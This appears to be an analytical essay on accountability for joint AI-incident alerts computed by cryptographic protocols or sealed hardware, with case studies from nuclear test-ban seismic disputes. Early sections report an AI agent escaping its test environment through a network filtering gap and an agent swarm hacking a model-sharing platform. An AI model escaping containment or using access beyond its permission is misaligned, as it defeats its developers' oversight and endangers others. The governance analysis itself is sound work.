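# Accountability and Dispute Resolution When No Human Custodian Sees Shared AI Incident Data

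## How an AI alert could be computed from data nobody reads

A joint alert is a warning drawn from the confidential data of two or more states and released to all of them. For AI, the data would be records of incidents, such as a model that got out of its test environment or a cyberattack that AI agents carried out. States guard such records, above all from their rivals. They could give the records to a human custodian, a trusted person or body that reads all the data and reports only the findings the states have agreed to share. Or they could use a machine custodian, which is a set of cryptographic protocols or sealed hardware that does the same job without anyone reading the data. Each contributing state (one that enters data) would then learn only whether the warning level had been reached and what that answer implies about the other states' records.

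No government has announced a machine custodian for AI incidents, though the technical parts exist. Such a custodian would make it hard to hold anyone accountable for mistakes. A joint alert can be false, when the true incident records do not justify it, or missed, when they do justify one but none is issued. Either mistake could be damaging between rivals, and somebody would have to explain it, but nobody is allowed to see the records needed to do so.

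### Why a state would want the warning and hide the record

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* is a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

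A case from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply the definition. OpenAI was training an AI agent on a search task using a stored copy of the web, and the agent was not supposed to reach the live internet. On 20 September it found a gap in the domain name filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further for weaknesses.

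The behaviour was unexpected and the event was discrete, but it probably did not endanger anybody or call for a large-scale response. A break-in two months earlier comes closer. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A joint system would need an agreed way to grade such events, and Karson and Koh point out that Washington and Beijing have no shared definitions to start from.

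A government that gets an early warning from a rival can protect its own networks and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Karson and Koh give the examples of an autonomous system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a powerful model and spread it across the world's networks, and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires the two sides to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

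OpenAI's account of its own lapse also shows why a state would rather not hand over the record. It identifies the weak point in the company's network controls. A foreign intelligence service that read such a record before the repair would know where to attack, and a fuller record could reveal what the model was able to do and how closely its developer was watching. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem that states believe the openness needed to show compliance with an agreement makes them less secure. The two leading AI powers already distrust each other. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China called the accusation groundless.

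### The channels governments have agreed so far

Less than three weeks after that accusation, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version uses "AI incidents" instead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what kind of notice each side would give.

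In November the channel was still a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that each side would be able to use it to send a rapid warning when something went seriously wrong with one of its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 20 November, after returning from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent described a separate understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That understanding would still allow a machine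 custodian, which only issues warnings, but it suggests that a person will have to read and interpret any warning that could lead to a military response.

Karson and Koh's proposal, published before the September agreement, is more detailed. Under it, the channel would be voluntary, limited to technical facts, housed in civilian agencies and used regularly between emergencies. On the American side, the State Department might lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry might work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. The poor record of the older lines between the two capitals is part of the case for a new one. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice before a call, and Chinese officials did not answer the Beijing-Washington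 hotline after the embassy bombing in Belgrade in 1999 or after the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

Karson and Koh exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and wider disputes over AI governance from their channel, and incidents that look like a hostile act by a state go elsewhere. These exclusions are a sensible way to get two suspicious governments to talk, but they are also the part of the design that matters most for accountability. A state that believed it had received a false warning could not dispute it within the channel.

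A wider group made a looser commitment on 9 November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the call commits them to shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

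All of these are arrangements between people, as was the early warning centre for missile launches that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2000 but never opened. One official decides what to disclose, and another hears it, can ask questions, and knows who answered them. None of the published plans has a machine take in both sides' records and report a result.

Harack and colleagues come nearer to that by proposing a data centre that rival states would verify together and that could run computations on secret data without exposing it. It is meant for checking how states develop and use AI, which they think could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. They are more cautious about agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies by computation, which they judge not verifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of such effort.

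### The tools

Suppose two states, A and B, each enter a whole-number severity score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse incidents. Both states receive an alert if their scores add up to at least 120. Neither state wants the other to see its score.

**Secure computation** uses cryptographic protocols to let parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. For example, suppose state A has a score of 30 and state B has a score of 45, and both keep only the last three digits of any number they reach. A picks a random number, 612, and keeps it. It sends B 418, because 612 + 418 = 1,030, which counts as 30. B can learn nothing about A's score from 418 alone, because for every possible score there is some number A might have kept that would fit. B splits its 45 in the same way, keeping 907 and sending 138 to A. Each state then adds the two pieces it holds. A gets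 612 + 138 = 750, and B gets 418 + 907 = 1,325, which counts as 325. These totals add up to 1,075, which counts as 75, the sum of the scores. Neither state has seen that sum yet, because each has only its own total.

If they showed each other their totals at this point, B could subtract 45 from 75 and learn A's score. So they keep the pieces apart and express the test "is the sum at least 120?" as a long chain of additions and multiplications on binary digits. Each side can do the additions alone, as above, but for the multiplications they must exchange further messages, masked with random numbers. At the end they combine only their pieces of the final answer, yes or no. Methods of this kind are already in use. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used one to compile pay statistics on 166,705 employees of 114 companies that would not release their raw figures.

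Cryptographers define the security of such a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary helper that nobody can bribe or hack. The helper takes a number from each party, computes the result and returns it. The protocol is secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than when dealing with the helper. This standard is demanding, but the helper doesn't check whether the numbers are true. A state can enter 80 when its real score is 30 without breaking the protocol, and the result will still be correct for the numbers entered.

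The number of parties also matters. If most participants are honest, some protocols can deliver the result to every honest party even when others drop out. Two states that distrust each other cannot rely on an honest majority, and with general-purpose two-party protocols, one side may be able to get the result and quit before the other receives it.

**Trusted hardware** is a chip that runs a program in a sealed area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering it. A and B would each encrypt their score so that only the sealed area could decrypt it. The program inside would add the two scores, compare the sum with 120 and send out the result. This is much faster than secure computation and easier to understand, but both states must trust the chip.

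Part of that trust rests on **attestation**, a signed statement from the chip that identifies the program it is running, usually by a short digital fingerprint of the code. Before sending its score, B compares this fingerprint with that of the program both states have read and approved. If they match, and the chip is sound, B knows that the approved program will handle its data, though not whether that program is a good one. Because the signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, B must trust the manufacturer to be honest and the chip to resist tampering. That is hard for a government whose rival may have influence over the factory.

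A **commitment** fixes a value now and hides it until its owner opens it for checking. To commit to the score 30, A draws a long random number r and publishes c = H(30, r), where H is a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a short output and that nobody can feasibly reverse. If A left out r, B could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. To open the commitment, A reveals 30 and r, and B repeats the calculation. A cannot pretend that the score was 80, because no practical computer could find another random number that gives the same c with 80. A commitment stops A from changing the score later, but A can still commit to a false score and open it successfully.

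The last tool is the **zero-knowledge proof**, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A could use one to convince B, without opening the seal, that A's sealed score lies between 0 and 100 or that it matches the number A entered into the computation. The check always accepts a true statement and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false one. Related techniques can produce proof that a party departed from the protocol. All these proofs concern numbers and messages, so they can bear on whether an agent really escaped from a laboratory in A only if someone B trusts has signed a record of what happened.

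### What B can learn from an alert

If the true scores are 30 and 45, the sum is 75 and no alert should go out. If the first score is 85 instead, the sum is 130 and an alert should go out. In both cases A can change the outcome by entering a different number.

| A's true score | A enters | B enters (its true score) | Sum entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 75 | No alert, correctly |
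| 30 | 80 | 45 | 125 | False alert |
| 85 | 85 | 45 | 130 | Alert, correctly |
| 85 | 30 | 45 | 75 | Missed alert |

B sees only its own score of 45 and the result. If there is an alert, B can infer that A entered at least 75, since 120 − 45 = 75. This narrows A's possible scores from 101 to 26. No cryptography can prevent this disclosure, because it follows from the result itself. If there is no alert, B knows that A entered 74 or less.

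In each case, B learns something about what A entered, which may not be what happened. B cannot tell the false alert in the second row from the correct one in the third. The missed alert is worse in one respect, because B will be wrongly reassured that A's score is at most 74 when the true score is 85. A could enter the same 30 through carelessness or deliberate deceit. Karson and Koh call incident reporting inside both countries underdeveloped, so the officials who enter A's score may never have heard of the incident.

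How much B learns about A's score depends on the score B enters. If B enters 19 or less, there can be no alert because A's score cannot exceed 100, so B learns nothing. If B enters 100, an alert tells B only that A entered at least 20. But if A's score stayed the same and B could run the computation as often as it liked, a dishonest B could choose entries that each cut the remaining range roughly in half, and find any score of A's from 20 upwards in seven runs. Some of those runs would probably set off false alerts. The obvious remedy is to allow each state one sealed score per period, though this would delay the warning if matters got worse between scores.

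### Where an error could come from

False entries are the simplest way for the system to go wrong, but the rule itself may also be poor. If a catastrophe in A scores 100 and B enters 10 after a quiet month, no alert is raised, although B might badly want to know. The program may also fail to carry out the rule. If the states agreed on "at least 120" and a programmer writes "more than 120", scores of 75 and 45, which total exactly 120, raise no alert. If reviewers on both sides missed the mistake, the chip would still correctly attest to that program.

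A state can make one limited check itself. If B entered 10 and receives an alert, B knows that something has failed, because no permitted score from A could have brought the sum to 120. If B entered 45, it can't make this check, because a permitted score from A could have brought the sum to 120. The table applies only if nobody opens the scores afterwards.

| Source of error | How it might look between A and B | Who could notice |
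|---|---|---|
| False or withheld input | A enters 80 when its true score is 30, or leaves a grave incident out of its score | Officials in A who know the true records, if A recorded the incident at all. B only from outside evidence, such as intelligence or damage to its own networks |
| Badly chosen rule | A enters 100 and B enters 10, and no alert goes out | Anyone who studies the rule in advance. In the event itself A, which knows that it entered 100 |
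| Faulty code | The program tests for "more than 120", so 75 and 45 raise no alert | Reviewers who read or test the program. Attestation does not help if both states approved the faulty version |
| Compromised hardware | The chip sends an alert whatever the scores are, or leaks one state's score to the other | Whoever tampered with it, and possibly an inspector with physical access. A state that entered less than 20 and still received an alert |
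| A party that quits midway | A gets the answer and breaks off before B has it | B, at once, though B may be unable to tell a deliberate exit from a failed connection |
| Misreading of the output | B's officials take an alert as proof of an attack by A, or take silence as proof that A has had no serious incident | Anyone who compares B's conclusion with the rule. A, if B's reaction gives the mistake away |

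## What accountability requires and what a human custodian provides

Officials in A may know that they entered 80 when the true score was 30, but that doesn't help B unless somebody can make them explain it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

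If B disputes a joint alert, the actor could be A's government, the programmers, the chip maker or whoever runs the system. The forum could be a commission of the two states or a panel of arbitrators. If B's ministers overreacted to the alert, the forum could be B's parliament. Karson and Koh's proposed channel would have no such forum.

### What accountability is not

Suppose a clerk in A types 80 instead of 30, and B responds to the false alert by taking a hospital network offline for a day. The clerk caused the harm, but so far nobody has to answer for it. The minister in charge of the clerk's office might have to, despite having caused none of it.

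A might have promised to pay for such losses whatever their cause. It would then be liable, and it could pay B without mentioning the clerk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that considering only who must pay neglects other valuable parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one did.

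If A were fully transparent and published its incident records, B would learn the true score, but nobody in A would have to answer B's questions. Verifiability also differs from accountability. Attestation would confirm that the approved program ran, but B would still not know why the clerk typed 80. A minister who must appear before a committee is accountable to it even if the committee cannot check every answer, though the committee will find it harder to reach a sound judgement.

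### How blame gets lost

Several people usually contribute to an error. A clerk types the wrong number, a supervisor signs it off, a committee has set the threshold too low, and reviewers in both states have approved the program. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argues that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead judge each official by causal and volitional criteria, which are roughly whether the person's act or failure to act helped to bring about the result and whether the person acted freely and knowingly.

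Officials have corresponding excuses. The supervisor could say that the alert would have gone out anyway, or that nobody had mentioned the true score. A machine custodian makes it much easier to plead ignorance, because its designers aim to keep everyone from seeing the data, so the people who run it can truthfully say they didn't know what A entered.

Computers make it possible to avoid accountability in other ways. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, revisit four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is many hands. Another is treating bugs as unavoidable, which would let the programmer who wrote "more than 120" instead of "at least 120" dismiss the mistake. A third is blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, as B's ministers might after acting rashly on an alert. The fourth is that companies own software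 without being liable for the harm it does, which could well be true of the chip's manufacturer.

### What a human custodian does besides the sum

Suppose A and B instead give their records to a small office in a neutral country. The office adds up the scores and announces whether they reach 120, but it also does many things that the states may not have thought to write into the agreement. Nobody runs either kind of custodian for AI incidents, so the comparison below is based on how each would work.

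| What the human custodian does | Example | With a machine custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Questions an odd entry | A's score jumps from 30 to 80 in a week, and the custodian phones A to ask why | Mostly lost. The program can reject a score of 800, or flag a sudden jump if the states wrote that test into it, but it cannot judge A's explanation |
| Asks for more | The custodian wants to see the network logs behind the score | Lost, unless the states agreed in advance what else to enter and when |
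| Explains a finding | The custodian tells B that the alert comes from one grave incident and not from many small ones, without naming the laboratory | Lost. Anyone can explain the rule, but nobody can explain what set it off this time |
| Corrects a finding | The custodian notices that A and B have both counted the same incident, and withdraws the alert | Partly kept. The states can enter new scores and run the program again, but nobody sees both records and notices the overlap |
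| Remembers | The custodian recalls that A's last three reports came in late and too low | Partly kept. The system can store entries and times, but nobody can compare the sealed entries with what later came to light |
| Testifies | The custodian tells an inquiry what A reported and how A answered questions about it | Lost. Attestation identifies the program that ran, and says nothing about what A knew |
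| Takes the blame | The head of the office resigns after a false alert | Lost. Blame can fall only on the people who entered the data, chose the rule or built the system |

In Bovens's scheme, the human custodian is both an actor that must answer for its own findings and the best witness a forum could call about the conduct of A and B. A machine custodian fills neither role. Losing the witness is probably worse than losing the actor, because another official can take the blame for a false alert, but no other outsider has seen the records.

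Human custodians have failings too. They can leak, take bribes, favour one side or misjudge what they read, which is why states want a machine custodian. Where a body issues warnings, the law may also protect it from lawsuits. These limits are a reason to examine how well an existing expert body does when rival states disagree about what its data mean.

### The test ban data centre

The closest working example is the CTBTO in Vienna, the organisation set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. It collects measurements from around the world of tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of a planned 337 facilities are in operation. The treaty is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

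The measurements go to the International Data Centre, which shares them with the member states. This makes it a favorable case for testing what a human custodian can achieve, because both the experts and the disputing governments can see the inputs.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation* (Kitov, 2026) describes the automatic first steps in processing seismic data. At each station, a program compares the strength of the signal over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Another program then searches for places and times at which a single event could have produced the arrivals at several stations. After three rounds, it produces a list of probable events.

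Analysts go through this list and publish the results as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Only about 60% of the events in the bulletin grew out of the final automatic list. The rest came from other procedures, including searches that started from scratch. This shows that a well-tested automatic system can leave a lot for people to find. We can't use the figure to estimate how many joint alerts a machine custodian would get wrong, because a threshold test on two scores is much simpler than finding earthquakes.

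The analysts leave it to governments to decide whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, explain that the job of the centre's prototype, then in Virginia, was to supply data to the national centres of the treaty's signatories, which would make that decision themselves. Each government therefore judges the evidence for itself, even when it is the one making an accusation.

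### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997 a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has a nuclear test site. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts at first told senior officials that it came from a nuclear explosion. Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology.

The prototype centre used the shared data to locate the tremor automatically within about an hour, although the nearest station in the network, in northern Norway, was out of action. A few days later its experts published a location close to the automatic one, under the Kara Sea. Richards and Kim note that different assumptions about the Earth's structure shifted the estimate but never put it on land. The sea there is around 400 metres deep, and they thought a secret test in such a place was not credible without other evidence, such as a huge drilling operation. Ringdal (1997) reported that independent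 analyses by Norwegian and Russian seismologists agreed, placing the tremor at least 100 kilometres from the test site.

Other evidence came from outside the treaty's network. A research station in Finland had recorded both the 1997 tremor and a 1990 Soviet nuclear test. Explosions produce strong compression waves relative to shear waves, but the tremor's compression waves were relatively weak, as in an earthquake. An aftershock also followed about four hours later, which is normal for an earthquake, whereas any aftershock from a small nuclear test at that site would be undetectable.

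Washington took much longer, more than two months, to rule out a nuclear explosion, and at the end of August official spokesmen were still saying that the event had "explosive characteristics", according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). In the meantime the director of the prototype centre was due to present the data at a research symposium, but the Pentagon withdrew the permission it had given for the talk. A human custodian can testify unless a government with power over the custodian prevents it.

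The CIA (1997) finally issued a statement on 4 November, after four outside experts had reviewed the case. The agency said the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with activity at the test site and was not nuclear. It also said the seismic data could not show for certain whether the event was an explosion or an earthquake, though Richards and Kim had no doubt which it was. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya that same month. Russia said these were permitted experiments without nuclear material, according to Arms Control Association coverage.

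The shared data showed where the tremor happened, which was enough to reject the accusation, but they could not show what Russia was doing at its test site. The expert panel was a forum of sorts, since it examined how the intelligence agencies had analysed the event and reported their judgements to policymakers and Congress. But the CIA's director had chosen its members, all of them Americans, and Russia had no say in it.

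### The accusation against China, 2026

The second dispute is still open. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. In the same speech, published as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academies of Sciences report that found decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-tonne test would look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tonnes.

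Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on the day of the speech. He said that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that it had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Five days later, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reported that China's ambassador in Vienna had cited Floyd in rejecting the accusation.

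On 17 February both sides gave more details. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time of 9:18 GMT, a station in Kazakhstan and a magnitude of 2.75. He says in the transcript of the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026) that there is "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. In his second statement, published by the CTBTO (2026) that day, Floyd said that the network detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

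The two CTBTO statements are compatible, but a reader of the first might think that nothing had happened. The CTBTO disclosed the two small events only after journalists asked further questions. Yeaw, who accused the organisation of having claimed that it could detect any test anywhere, welcomed its new candour about the network's limits as overdue. A machine custodian with a threshold of 500 tonnes would have returned only "no".

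More analysis has not produced agreement. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal at 9:18 whose strong compression waves could fit an explosion. NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of known events. He found 30 possible events in the region, where the official bulletin had listed one. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry, but analysts have not yet reviewed them.

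Here the shared data established that something small had happened, and roughly when and where, but they could not show what it was, even though every government involved had access to them. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from a German research institute, finds the seismic evidence inconclusive but adds that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. China's foreign ministry calls the charge "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless", and nobody can make it say more. Floyd pointed out that the treaty contains procedures for dealing with disputed claims, which states can use only once it is in force. The United States, which made the charge, and China are both among the countries that have not ratified the treaty, so both have helped to keep those procedures unavailable.

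There have been consequences even without a judgement. Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that in August Yeaw was still using the suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations to resume testing. A disputed AI alert could similarly keep influencing decisions while the dispute remains unresolved.

It would also be harder to investigate. Seismic waves cross borders, and stations in third countries record them with or without the consent of the state concerned. If an AI agent escapes its test environment but never leaves the laboratory in A, people outside A may have nothing to measure. Even a human custodian would then depend heavily on what A chose to hand over.

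### The sceptical argument

The case against machine custodians can be put in four steps.

1. A forum can hold an actor to account only if it can tell whether that actor caused the error.
2. To tell, it must see the inputs.
3. With a machine custodian, no forum can see them.
4. So nobody can be held to account.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. But each of the three is open to challenge.

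The claim that a forum must know who caused the error has some support in the literature. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Bovens's definition is less demanding and only requires the actor to justify its conduct. A commission could ask whether A keeps a proper incident register and whether a second official checks each score, without knowing if a particular score was false. It could also criticise the programmer who wrote "more than 120" without knowing whether the slip had ever suppressed an alert. If a forum could judge duties like these and attach consequences to them, and that were enough for accountability, the first step would fail. A sceptic would reply that A has then answered for its procedures and not for the false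 alert, and that a state with excellent procedures can still lie. The states could agree that A's minister must take the blame regardless, but Thompson rejects that kind of automatic blame at the top.

A forum would not need to see the inputs if other evidence could identify the culprit. If B entered a score below 20 and still received an alert, the fault must lie in the system, and B could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the forum that its sealed score was that low. Evidence from outside the system can also be enough. Nobody had to read Russia's files to show that the 1997 tremor was under the sea, and an attack by AI agents may leave traces on B's own networks. Cases like the clerk's are harder because the scores are all within the permitted range and nothing has happened outside A. The Chinese case does not refute this step, which requires only that seeing the inputs be necessary, not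 sufficient. But it suggests that even a human custodian who saw everything might sometimes be unable to name a culprit.

The claim that no forum can see the inputs may be too strong. A machine custodian keeps A's records from B and from the people who run the system, but A still has them and could show them to a judge both states trust. Alternatively, the states could agree to open the sealed scores once the weakness they reveal has been repaired. If a forum could reliably inspect the inputs in one of these ways without causing the damage that secrecy was meant to prevent, the third step would fail. A state that has lied has the most to lose from disclosure and would be the least likely to agree to it afterward, so the states would have to commit to it before submitting any scores. Even then, to check whether A's score was true, the forum would need the incident records themselves and some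 reason to believe that A had not rewritten them.

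## What secure computation and trusted hardware can prove about misconduct

A forum can sometimes prove who caused an error without seeing anyone's incident data. Suppose the true scores are again 30 and 45 and both states enter them honestly, so no alert should go out. Near the end of the computation, each state holds one piece of the answer. The pieces add up to 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert, still keeping only the last three digits. A holds 640 and B holds 360, which add up to 1,000 and count as 0. But A announces 641, so the total counts as 1 and both states receive a false alert.

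A forum can blame A without seeing either score, because it only has to know that the protocol required A to announce a different number. So the second step of the sceptical argument, that a forum must see the inputs to tell who caused an error, is too broad if a protocol can supply this kind of proof. Several protocols can, although some work much better among ten states than between two.

### What cryptographers mean by accountability

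Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, pointed out that many protocols depend on partly trusted parties such as notaries, and that cryptographers had no convincing general definition of what it takes to hold them accountable. Their own definition starts from a goal, which describes how a run of the protocol should turn out. For A and B, the goal could be that an alert goes out if the entered scores add up to at least 120, and not otherwise. A judge then examines the evidence from each run. This judge is a checking procedure, which anybody can often carry out, and it must meet two conditions:

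- Completeness: if a run violates the goal, the judge blames someone.
- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.

Since an attacker can always get lucky, the precise version uses probabilities:

Pr(the run violates the goal and the judge gives no adequate verdict) ≤ δ + a negligible amount

Pr(the judge blames an honest party) ≤ a negligible amount

The tolerance δ measures how much cheating can go undetected. *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* (Küsters and Müller, 2017) explains why it is rarely zero in an election. Some voters never check that their ballots appear on the public list, so an attacker who drops a few ballots may not be caught. The tolerance applies only to the first condition. A protocol may miss some cheating, but it must practically never blame an innocent party. That seems the right priority between rival states, because a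 false accusation could do as much harm as a false alert.

Verifiability is a weaker requirement, because the judge only has to notice that something went wrong and doesn't have to name anyone. Küsters and colleagues proved that it is a restricted form of accountability. Küsters and Müller think it is usually not enough for elections. It would not be enough for alerts either, since a culprit nobody can identify is free to do the same thing again.

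When Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions, they found unexpected weaknesses, and they concluded that one protocol was unusable until they repaired it. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) notes that they had to design a separate judge for each protocol. Somebody would therefore have to design and test one for joint alerts.

This idea is narrower than Bovens's. The judge does not ask A to explain itself, and nothing happens to A unless somebody acts on the verdict. A forum would use the verdict as evidence, then ask A's government its own questions.

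### "A misbehaved" and "A or B misbehaved"

*AUC*, by Graf, Küsters and Rausch, presents Accountable Universal Composability, a framework for proving that a protocol's guarantees still hold when it becomes part of a larger system. Verdicts in this framework are logical formulas. For example, dis(A) ∧ (dis(B) ∨ dis(C)) means that A is dishonest and so is at least one of B and C. The formulas have no sign for "not", so a verdict cannot clear a party.

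A verdict is fair if the formula is true. For two states, the possibilities are:

| Who really cheated | Is dis(A) fair? | Is dis(A) ∨ dis(B) fair? |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes |
| B alone | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither, because the network lost a message | No | No |

An outsider who sees the verdict dis(A) knows whom to question. The verdict dis(A) ∨ dis(B) only rules out an innocent explanation such as a lost message, so an outsider who already suspected foul play learns nothing from it. This second verdict would be more useful in a group of ten states, because the other eight could continue without A and B. They could also wait for another verdict. If they got "A or B" in March and "A or C" in April, they would have good reason to suspect A, although B and C might both have cheated.

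B can learn more from the weaker verdict than outsiders can. If B is sure that it followed the protocol and that nobody has tampered with its computers, it can rule itself out and conclude that A cheated. Outsiders can't rely on B's word for this, because B would make the same claim if it were guilty.

A judge's conclusions also depend on the evidence it may use. Graf and colleagues' public judge uses only information that everyone can see, so any third country could repeat the check. A local judge belongs to one participant and can also use that participant's private data. In an online election, for example, a voter may be the only person who can tell that her ballot is missing from the list, but she might be lying. A mandated judge is an outside auditor to whom the participants give evidence they cannot publish.

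B's own experts would act as a local judge. They might correctly conclude that A had cheated, but everyone else would have only B's word for it. B could then show its data in confidence to a mandated judge that both states had accepted beforehand. This judge would be a kind of human custodian, but might need to see only the disputed messages and not the incident records.

Even the verdict dis(A) does not show that A caused the error, because the formula is true whenever A is under an attacker's control, whether or not A's conduct made any difference. Suppose A sends a malformed message that has no effect, and in the same run B falsifies the answer. Unless the designers had set stricter rules, a judge could fairly blame A alone. For this sort of reason, *Program Actions as Actual Causes* argues that a log alone gives no justifiable basis for deciding who is accountable, and that one must also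 determine which actions caused the violation. The sceptic, who wants to know who caused the error, could make the same objection.

### From a broken run to a named culprit

When most parties may be dishonest, protocols usually guarantee security with abort, meaning that the parties either get the right answer or the run stops. SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols, does this by attaching a hidden check number to every hidden number, using a key that no party knows in full. If A announces 641, the check almost certainly fails and the run stops, preventing a false alert.

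A party can also suppress a true alert by stopping the run. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, by Baum, Orsini and colleagues, warns that under this guarantee a cheating party can keep the others from getting an answer while remaining anonymous. The paper's remedy is identifiable abort, which ensures that if a cheating party stops the run, the honest parties all agree on the identity of at least one cheating party. They can then exclude that party before starting again.

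That would be a real improvement for five states but adds almost nothing for two. With only two, B is the sole honest party, so it has nobody to agree with, and it could already work out that A cheated. If B excludes A, it has nobody left to compute with.

*Accountable Private Set Cardinality for Distributed Measurement* (Fenske, Mani and colleagues, 2022) presents a working system of this kind for Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The system counts distinct items, such as users, across many observers without revealing what any one of them saw. A small group of computing parties combines the observations. If one of these parties spoils a run, the system stops and identifies at least one malicious party. In tests, it counted tens of thousands of distinct observations from tens to hundreds of observers within hours, fast enough for daily use. A similar system could keep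 A and B from counting the same AI incident twice, provided both gave the incident the same label.

Identifiable abort does not by itself help B convince anyone outside the system. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the published record of a run, including someone who took no part, can check whether the result is correct, even if every participant was corrupt. A third country could use this to show that an alert did not follow from the entered scores. But it would not learn whether A or B was responsible, because the audit only checks the result.

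Audits of this type now take little computing time. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which participants publish commitments to their inputs, and the servers produce a short zero-knowledge proof that they computed the answer from those inputs. A test auction with 125 bidders and 32 servers took about four minutes, roughly 10% longer than without the proof, and an auditor could check the proof in about 50 milliseconds. A joint alert with two scores and one threshold would be a much smaller computation.

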